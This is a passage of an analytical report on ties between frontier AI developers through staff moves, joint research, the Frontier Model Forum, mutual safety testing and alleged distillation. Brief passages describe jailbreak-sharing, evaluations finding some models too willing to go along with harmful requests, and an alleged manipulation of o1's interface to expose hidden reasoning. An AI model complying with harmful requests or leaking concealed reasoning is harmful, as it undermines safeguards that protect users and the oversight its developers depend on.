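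The two data companies also disagree about the size of the gap. SignalFire's figures for engineers in 2025 are 2.68 arrivals per departure at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Anthropic is ahead in both sets, but Zeki's ratio for it is eight times as high. The data companies count different roles, which could explain part of the difference. Still, SignalFire's 2.68 is hard to reconcile with its own finding that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff stay for at least two years. At that retention rate, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its staff a year. With 2.68 hires per departure, it would grow by only 17 percent a year, and it was growing far faster than that. The order of the AI companies is more trustworthy than any of the ratios.

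### People who leave together

People at frontier AI developers often leave in groups, but job records treat each move as a separate decision. Anthropic began when a group of senior OpenAI staff left around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with the company's approach to safety (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before it announced itself (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*).

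A spin-off adds a competitor to the race. In Han and colleagues' model of a race among several teams, safe play spreads only when the risk of disaster is above a threshold. A third team raises that threshold from 0.78 to 0.88 if unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast as safe ones. People who leave a developer because they find it reckless can make safe play harder to sustain by starting a rival, even if they are careful themselves. Fletcher and Khan see something like this in Anthropic's history, where the founders partly hoped to moderate the race but the company ended up speeding it up.

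Many people who leave for a new lab don't stay there. Three founding members of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI together in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman suggest that new labs lose staff because they can't match the cash pay of larger companies, their shares are riskier, they may have trouble getting enough chips, and they often have no product. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures were mostly about money.

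Small labs like this one matter even if they are too far behind to be in the race. Andrew Tulloch helped to build OpenAI's GPT-4o, co-founded Thinking Machines and then joined Meta. A map of only the twelve frontier developers would show no tie from OpenAI to Meta, because it leaves out Thinking Machines. A modeller who wants to trace know-how should keep such companies as extra nodes, just as Nvidia and Amazon are useful ones in the money layer.

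Large companies can also hire a whole team by paying the start-up that employs it. Google paid about $2.7 billion for the team at the chatbot company Character.AI, partly to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the start-up, according to IT之家's *谷歌再失AI人才，两名Gemini核心骨干转投Anthropic* (2026). Shazeer had left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped develop. He returned to help lead Gemini but moved to OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI was also partly a hiring deal.

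Such a deal belongs in both the money layer and the hiring layer, with a note that it is the same event, so that a model that adds the layers together doesn't count it twice. If 30 people move in one deal, that is closer to one decision than to 30, and a statistical test that treats the moves as independent will find patterns that aren't there.

### Contracts and pay that slow people down

A non-compete clause bars someone who leaves a company from joining a rival for a set time. In 2025, DeepMind reportedly used clauses of six to twelve months for some of its AI researchers and kept paying them while they had no work. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have their headquarters, voids almost all non-competes. English courts can enforce reasonable ones, so these clauses are probably most useful to DeepMind in London.

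These clauses also affect the data. If a researcher leaves DeepMind in March 2026 and can't start at a rival until March 2027, the tie appears a year late, and in the meantime the researcher may seem to have gone nowhere. The know-how is also a year old on arrival, which is a long time in this field. In a race model, a non-compete is best treated as delaying the tie rather than removing it.

When a company can't forbid its staff to leave, it can offer them money to stay. Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, to keep them from joining a start-up by its former chief scientist. Shares that will soon be easy to sell also help a company keep or attract staff. DeepMind staff told Nolan in 2026 that stock in OpenAI and Anthropic was one reason for leaving, since both companies were expected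 to go public. Anthropic has now done so, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that its newly rich staff will leave. If they do, the 22 to 1 ratio from 2025 will soon be out of date.

### What a move carries

The evidence is strongest for the transfer of know-how. Li and colleagues cite older research on "learning by hiring", in which companies gained knowledge from a rival by recruiting its engineers, though how much they gained depended on the circumstances. There are also convincing individual cases among frontier AI developers. At OpenAI, Jared Kaplan worked on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power. He then co-founded Anthropic, which based its strategy on that work. But companies don't always use the know-how that new hires bring. Fletcher and Khan argue that Igor Babuschkin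 brought deep experience of reinforcement learning from DeepMind to xAI, and that xAI never used it systematically.

Li and colleagues looked for the benefits of hiring in share prices. A firm whose PageRank in AI hiring was one standard deviation higher (on a logarithmic scale) was worth about 2.3 percent more the next year, after they allowed for workforce size and other differences. Firms that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10 percent more than similar firms that didn't. This is weak evidence that people carry valuable knowledge, because a company with good prospects attracts both staff and investors. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found no clear matching rise in earnings.

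Friendships clearly affect who moves. Two colleagues from the AlphaFold protein project followed John Jumper from Google to Anthropic within weeks in June 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, has noticed that people who leave DeepMind to start companies tend to take friends with them. Friendships that survive a move could also help rivals trust each other or let information leak between them. But these examples are of friends moving to the same employer, and they don't show that friendships between employers make a race calmer. Thirteen of the main AlphaFold paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind, so a researcher could check whether developers that employ former co-authors cooperate more often.

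Attitudes to safety are the hardest to trace and the most important for a race model. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, criticised the company's safety culture when he left, and joined Anthropic in 2024. Fletcher and Khan see a pattern in which people who care most about safety leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies, while commercially minded people stay or come back. The pattern fits the careers of several senior people, but the evidence is a network of about 60 prominent people whom Fletcher and Khan selected themselves, so it can't establish how common the pattern is among thousands of ordinary staff.

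If the pattern is real, hiring works differently from the imitation in the network model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, where a developer that copies a neighbour becomes more like it and the neighbour stays the same. Suppose two labs each have 100 employees, half of them careful, and 20 careful people move from the first lab to the second. Careful people now make up 37.5 percent of the first lab and about 58 percent of the second, so both labs have changed and become less alike. A lab can keep its know-how when employees take it elsewhere, but it loses the care those employees brought to their work. A modeller who uses hiring ties to decide who copies whose safety habits could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. It would be safer to let hiring spread know-how, which affects speed, and to test both the assumption that new staff make labs more alike in safety and the assumption that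 they make them less alike.

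## What do rival developers do together?

Staff have moved between most developers outside China, but the evidence of deliberate cooperation mostly concerns five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies warn each other about attacks on their models, write some papers together and support common standards. The participants are usually public, but the content and frequency of their exchanges mostly aren't, so it is hard to tell whether a relationship is active or only formal.

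### Counting joint papers

Joint papers are the easiest kind of cooperation to count, because each paper lists its authors and their employers. In a coauthorship network of organisations, each organisation is a node, and a tie links any two that appear on the same paper. A paper from n organisations therefore creates n(n − 1)/2 ties: one for two organisations, 15 for six and 190 for twenty.

Long author lists also inflate clustering, since every organisation on a paper gets a tie to every other, even if most of the authors never spoke to each other. This could mislead a race modeller, because in simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, hubs protected safe play better when clustering was high.

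One remedy is to divide each tie from a paper by n organisations by n − 1, so that every organisation gets a total weight of 1 from each joint paper. Suppose that labs A and B write two papers with no one else and a third with four other organisations. A simple count gives A and B a tie of 3 and every other pair a tie of 1. The correction changes these to 2.2 and 0.2, so the tie between A and B is eleven times as strong as the others instead of three times.

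Researchers at rival labs sometimes write papers together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), urges developers to preserve their ability to monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering. Its roughly 40 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. If every pair of developers with staff on the same paper counted as tied, this single position paper would link each of those four to the other three.

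Affiliations can also be misleading. If two colleagues write a paper at Google and one joins Anthropic before it is published, the paper may list both companies, but that tie belongs in the hiring layer.

### Companies and universities

Recent studies of AI papers mostly measure how companies work with universities rather than with each other. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) covers 20,549 papers from two leading conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. The researchers took affiliations from the papers themselves because publishers' databases cover these conferences badly. About 9 percent of the papers (1,919) had authors from both a company and a university. That share rose from around 2018 but had fallen back somewhat by 2022.

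Microsoft's research lab in Asia had 612 of these joint papers, Alibaba had 544 and the rest of Microsoft Research had 407. The counts for the ten most active companies add up to 2,105, which is more than the number of papers, so some papers must involve two of the ten. These overlaps may not show rivals writing together, because Microsoft is on the list twice and papers by its own two labs could explain the whole excess.

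The choice of conferences also affects who looks central. Google came only seventh among companies, with 57 joint papers. But *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that Google and Microsoft produced more papers on foundation models (large, general-purpose models) than any other institution. It covers 6,517 such papers from eight other conferences between 2022 and 2024, and attributes 4,851 to universities and 1,425 to companies. It credits each paper to a single institution, the first one listed for the senior author. This is reasonable for comparing output, but it can't show cooperation, because a paper from six organisations is recorded under only one of them.

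Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) ask whether companies and universities write together as often as chance would predict. They use about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. If a share p of all authors work at universities and the rest at companies, a paper with k randomly chosen authors includes both kinds with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a p of 0.7, close to what their data imply, random mixing would make 83 percent of five-author papers mixed. If only 20 percent are, the index is 20/83, or 0.24, where 1 means random mixing. Their monthly figures mostly lie between 0.23 and 0.37. Correcting for papers whose authors' employers were unclear, which made up more than a third of the 2025 sample, raises the figures to between 0.33 and 0.47.

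Maganur and Kejriwal go too far in seeing this as a sign of a deepening divide. People mostly write with colleagues at their own workplace rather than with co-authors picked at random from the whole field, so the index would be below 1 even if companies and universities got on very well. The trend is more informative, and it was roughly flat in most of the field.

The same comparison would be useful for pairs of rivals. Suppose 10,000 papers each list several organisations, with lab A appearing on 200 of them and lab B on 100. If the two were unrelated, about two papers would list both. Five joint papers, though few, would then be a sign of unusually close cooperation. None of these three studies reports such a count for frontier developers.

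Universities can also connect rivals indirectly. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers are Chinese, led by Zhejiang and Tsinghua. These probably work with both Microsoft and Alibaba. But a large university has thousands of researchers, and two companies that work with different departments may learn nothing about each other. As with Nvidia in the supply layer, keeping universities as separate nodes is safer than replacing them with ties between developers.

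### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing arrangement between rivals is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in June, its director, Meserole (2026), named six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. Five of the six are on the working list of twelve developers, so the Forum connects ten of the 66 possible pairs. It doesn't include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

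In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists these as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems; and worrying capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it.

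Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. But it doesn't give the number of exchanges, or show whether every member contributed or a couple provided most of the information. The best clue to how often people meet is the annual report's mention of "bi-monthly" meetings of biosafety experts, which can mean twice a month or every two months.

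Some of the Forum's work is easier to inspect. It manages a $12 million research fund, which had awarded over $9 million to outside researchers by November 2025. It has also published a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers, in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Ratings are based on how much a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies, and how easy it is to find and use. A common scale helps a company that receives a warning tell how urgent it is.

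Members can also cooperate against other developers. A marketing blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. If so, a friendly tie between two developers on the list is partly a defence against others on it. A model in which cooperation reduces hostility between all developers would leave this out.

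### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could see how the models behaved without them. They published the results in August, including Anthropic's finding that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to go along with harmful requests.

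This is better evidence of trust than shared membership, because each company gave its closest competitor the chance to embarrass it. The companies remained rivals, though. That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while still allowing access for safety tests. One round of tests is also weak evidence of a lasting relationship. A modeller should record the tests as two ties, one in each direction, both dated 2025, and add later ties only if there is evidence of further rounds.

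### Standards and pledges

Technical standards involve many more organisations and much weaker ties. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) supports common standards for AI agents, including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to other software. By October 2026 it had 305 members, among them the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. Counting every pair of members as tied would give 46,360 ties. Common standards may make rivalry fiercer, because customers can switch models more easily if every model connects to their software in the same way.

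Safety standards could eventually create stronger ties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and that it is based on the body through which US brokers regulate themselves. The authority would set rules for reporting accidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. Its ties are only proposed for now, but if it audits its members regularly, it will produce the kind of repeated, dated exchange that is missing from the Forum's public record.

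More than 30 other companies joined a security alliance led by Nvidia in July 2026. The three companies behind the planned authority were not among them (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

A pledge requires even less contact than a membership, because companies can sign one without exchanging anything with each other. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a British foundation drafted the text.

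### What staff sign together

Staff of rival companies sometimes act together without their employers. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), 1,171 a day later, and more than 1,300 by September. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request, which is for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

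The 20 signatories shown first on the statement's website include eight people from Anthropic, four from Google, and three each from Meta and OpenAI. Several are senior, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The site gives no breakdown by company for the rest.

These signatures shouldn't count as ties, because people can sign the same page without having met. They are more useful for describing each developer, for example by the share of its research staff who signed. That share could affect what a company can agree to. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, argues that top researchers are so hard to replace that any deal between the companies would need their support.

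A public statement can also change what developers expect of each other. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In the two-company game that Pham and colleagues describe, the effect of such knowledge depends on the maximum risk. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a company does better by playing safe only if it believes there is at least a 68 percent chance that its rival will do the same. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a 3 percent chance is enough. A credible sign that the rival wants to be careful could therefore change the company's decision at 60 percent, but not at 30 percent, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

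### Trust, restraint and publicity

The table suggests how a modeller could record each activity.

| Activity | Developers from the list of twelve | How often | How to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Not published | Ten weak ties, until counts of exchanges are available |
| Tests of each other's models | Anthropic, OpenAI | One round in 2025 | Two stronger ties, one in each direction |
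| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | One paper | Six ties, weighted down for the long author list |
| Planned standards authority | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Not yet running | Three proposed ties |
| Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed once | A property of each developer |
| Pacing the Frontier | Staff of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others | Signed once | A property of each developer |

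The case that cooperation builds trust is strongest for repeated exchange. A company that shares a warning each month can stop if its rival never sends one back, so both have a reason to keep sharing that membership in the same organization doesn't provide by itself.

It is less clear whether more openness makes a race safer, because different models give different results. Armstrong and colleagues find that danger can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose its level of safety once, so a team can't respond later to what its rivals do. Real developers can respond if they learn of a rival's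 progress in time, which favours the second, more recent model. The Forum's agreement covers worrying capabilities, and it would help most if members told each other about these before release.

Sharing useful safety information could make unsafe play more common in a race, even as it makes each unsafe developer less dangerous. Suppose that shared warnings make disasters less likely for careless developers as well as careful ones, and that the risk of disaster in Han and colleagues' model falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In a short two-developer race where s is 1.5, safe play spreads only if the risk is above 0.78, so the warnings would lead unsafe play to spread instead. This result comes from a simple model and is no reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak, but a modeller who adds safety cooperation should let it change the risk as well as the level of trust.

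Cooperation may also restrain competition. If rivals agree to release models more slowly, customers have less to choose from, whatever the motive. The Forum says its procedures comply with competition law, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the agreement. The planned authority raises a greater concern, because three leading companies would help decide which models need testing and what counts as passing. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier for competitors, especially developers of open models.

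Publicity is a simpler explanation for some of these arrangements. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. Publicity seems a fair explanation for pledges, which take little effort to sign. It is less convincing for the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, since a company that only wanted good publicity would be unlikely to invite its main rival to publish its models' faults.

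## How does knowledge pass between rivals without an agreement?

Rivals mostly learn from each other without an agreement, although OpenAI and Anthropic did agree to test each other's models in 2025. As of late 2026, the channel with the most evidence is distillation, mainly by Chinese developers from US developers' models. People close to the industry disagree about how much of China's progress it explains, and the question is hard to settle because two developers can independently reach the same result a few months apart.

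Rivals can learn know-how from each other, which helps them build better systems, and they can also learn their position, which is how far ahead or behind they are. A high test score published without the method reveals position but very little know-how. The distinction matters in a race model because know-how changes how fast a developer can go, while knowledge of position changes how much care it chooses to take.

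| Channel | What passes | Main direction | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods and test results | From developers that publish to everyone else | Citations |
| Released weights | A finished model that anyone can run, study and alter | From Chinese developers, and earlier from Meta, to everyone else | Downloads and credits in later models' documentation |
| A rival's products | Proof that something is possible, and a fair idea of position | From whoever releases first to everyone else | Almost none |
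| Distillation | Selected skills | From US to Chinese developers | Account records, papers and similar outputs |
| Leaks and theft | Code, designs and plans | Unknown outside the cases that reach court | Court records |

Staff who change jobs carry know-how too, and the hiring layer already covers them.

### Papers

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and every rival could use it. Google would probably not publish it today. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and one researcher could not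 imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

An embargo delays a tie, much as a non-compete clause does in the hiring layer. It may also lead knowledge to spread through staff moves instead. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks technical staff, think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to publish. The only evidence is that the rules tightened while DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures was falling, and shares in rival companies were another reason to leave. But if Zeki is right, some of the know-how that DeepMind kept out of its papers left with its staff, and that transfer won't appear in citation data.

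### Released weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it, though the training data and much of the method usually stay private. The best-known open models used to come from Meta. By February 2026, all the open models people were discussing came from China (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*).

Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling learned from Claude indirectly, and a map of direct ties would miss that link.

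Open weights and published methods can let rivals catch up very quickly. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that many Chinese companies took only about six months to get close to the best open models, and that some began only after DeepSeek's success.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the task. In July 2026, Kimi K3 went straight to the top of Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of models at web programming, and became the first open model to beat all the closed ones there (李 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). On CritPt, a physics benchmark, US labs were still far ahead in August (Lambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A single lag in months would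 average over these differences. It would also understate the lag in know-how, because a closed developer has its model for some time before releasing it.

### A rival's products

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning, but rivals could still see that the approach worked. Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that a demonstration alone, such as a nuclear explosion, can help others repeat an achievement by showing them that it is possible.

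DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek manipulated o1's software interface to expose the model's hidden reasoning. The tie between the companies is distillation if the accusation is true, but ordinary study of a rival's product if DeepSeek needed only to see what o1 could do. The release dates are consistent with both explanations.

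### How distillation works

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and a developer trains a "student" model on the answers. In one small published example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes the case, which comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

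Lambert explains that distillation matters most in supervised fine-tuning, an early stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A long stretch of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Fine-tuning uses on the order of a million questions. At Claude Fable 5's July 2026 price of $50 per million tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. Lambert adds that finding good questions is often the hardest part.

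### Who is accused of distilling whom

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described one attack with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so most accounts could have looked fairly ordinary on their own.

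In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The table also draws on Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) for its entry on Zhipu, which the agencies call Z.AI.

| Accused company | Alleged teachers | Alleged period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | From late 2024 |
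| Moonshot | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Late 2025 |
| Zhipu | Claude, GPT | By mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Late 2025 to early 2026 |

The first four companies are on the working list of twelve developers, so the advisory alleges 12 directed ties between frontier developers. The advisory does not name ByteDance. It says the companies got round regional restrictions through a grey market of middlemen called "transfer stations". MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write its own software, which could speed up a developer even if it never trained on the tool's answers.

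The advisory's details call for caution because some of the dates are impossible. According to the advisory, the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

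The tie between OpenAI and Alibaba has better support. AsiaOne reports that in an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Papers like this record a tie with a date and a direction, without relying on an accusation, but they only cover work that a company was willing to publish.

### The replies, and how much distillation explains

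China's foreign ministry called the advisory's claims unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (Chan (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* points out that the commerce ministry, when it answered earlier accusations about Kimi K3, both denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models at all and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

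Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to new architecture. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked Kimi K3 on other grounds but, according to 李, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Ball's concession is stronger evidence than Huang's denial, since OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had accused it of distillation earlier that year.

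According to the advisory, distillation is the core of how the six companies develop models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Either distillation or efficient engineering would explain how Chinese models narrowed the gap despite this difference in spending.

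Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, and that its effect is shrinking as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. On this evidence, distillation is common and useful, but calling it the main cause of China's progress overstates its role. It probably mattered more for the models of early 2025 than for Kimi K3.

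Distillation may also pass on skills without the safeguards that came with them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned of this in April 2026, though he was referring to safeguards for neutral and truthful output (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A race model should therefore treat distillation as a factor in a developer's speed. Distillation is a poor guide to who copies whose safety strategy, which is what imitation means in the network model of Cimpeanu and colleagues.

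### Trade secrets in court

Court cases are the main public record of stolen know-how, but few establish a tie between two frontier developers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and data-centre systems while working with two Chinese companies, neither of which is on the working list.

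xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its staff to obtain its secrets. A federal judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because it described what former employees had done but did not adequately allege that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets. An older case between developers of self-driving cars ended without any ruling on that question. Uber settled with Waymo, Google's sister company, in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, while denying that it had used Waymo's secrets.

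These outcomes should be recorded differently. Ding's conviction establishes a theft, xAI's first complaint is an allegation that failed as written, and Waymo's settlement leaves open whether any know-how reached Uber's cars. None of them measures how much a rival sped up, and thefts that nobody noticed are missing.

### What a delay can reveal

The obvious way to measure the flow of know-how is to time how long one developer's advance takes to appear elsewhere. Suppose a university publishes a new training method in October. Lab A releases a model with an unusual skill in January, lab B releases one with the same skill in May, and lab C follows in June. At least three different sequences of events could explain the four-month gap between A and B.

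| Explanation | What B did | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Collected A's answers in February, then trained on them in March and April | A's account records, or mistakes peculiar to A's model |
| Shared source | Started from the university's paper in October, with fewer chips than A | Citations of the paper, and experiments dated before January |
| Independent discovery | Started its own experiments in August | Dated records from before October |

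Even if A had blocked Lab C from using its model, C could have used it through a middleman or learned from B in May. C's success in June therefore wouldn't show that labs could succeed without copying A. Sources are harder to identify with more labs, because the last of twelve developers to acquire a skill could have learned it from any of the other eleven.

Copying takes time, so a very short delay between two models' releases can be evidence against it. The advisory claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replying sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Xian counted from 1 July, but Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Five weeks is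 enough to collect answers and do some fine-tuning on an existing model. Still, Lambert concludes that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3, because so much work follows the fine-tuning stage. The timing doesn't rule out that Moonshot used older Claude models, which had been available for months.

When dates can't show whether one developer learned from another, similarities between their models' outputs can help. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions wrong, and every question has four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 13. Giving the same wrong answer on 60 questions would point to a connection. It would not prove distillation, because both models may have learned the same errors from the same websites, and some wrong answers are common across models. Some Chinese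 models generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. This is more specific evidence than a shared wrong answer, though text written by Claude is also widespread on the web.

Citations show which papers a developer acknowledges. They miss methods it uses without publishing anything, and they include papers it cites only out of courtesy.

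A change in the rules could provide a better test. Suppose rivals took an average of eight months to adopt Google's methods before DeepMind's embargo and 13 months afterwards, while their delay for other developers' methods fell from eight months to seven. The embargo would then have added about six months (the five-month rise, plus the one-month fall expected without it). If the embargo added no delay, that would suggest rivals were learning from Google in some other way. Researchers could use the same method to compare delays before and after OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access from China, although the middlemen would blur the result.

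### Why knowing a rival's position can be dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare situations in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams and enmity e, the winner's level of safety, capped at 1, is as follows.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Average risk of disaster (two teams, e = 1, µ = 2) |
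|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 0% |
| Only their own (x) | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% |
| Everybody's | Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's margin | 42% |

The last formula comes from the runner-up's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader is secure only if overtaking isn't worthwhile, so s can't be higher than Δ/e.

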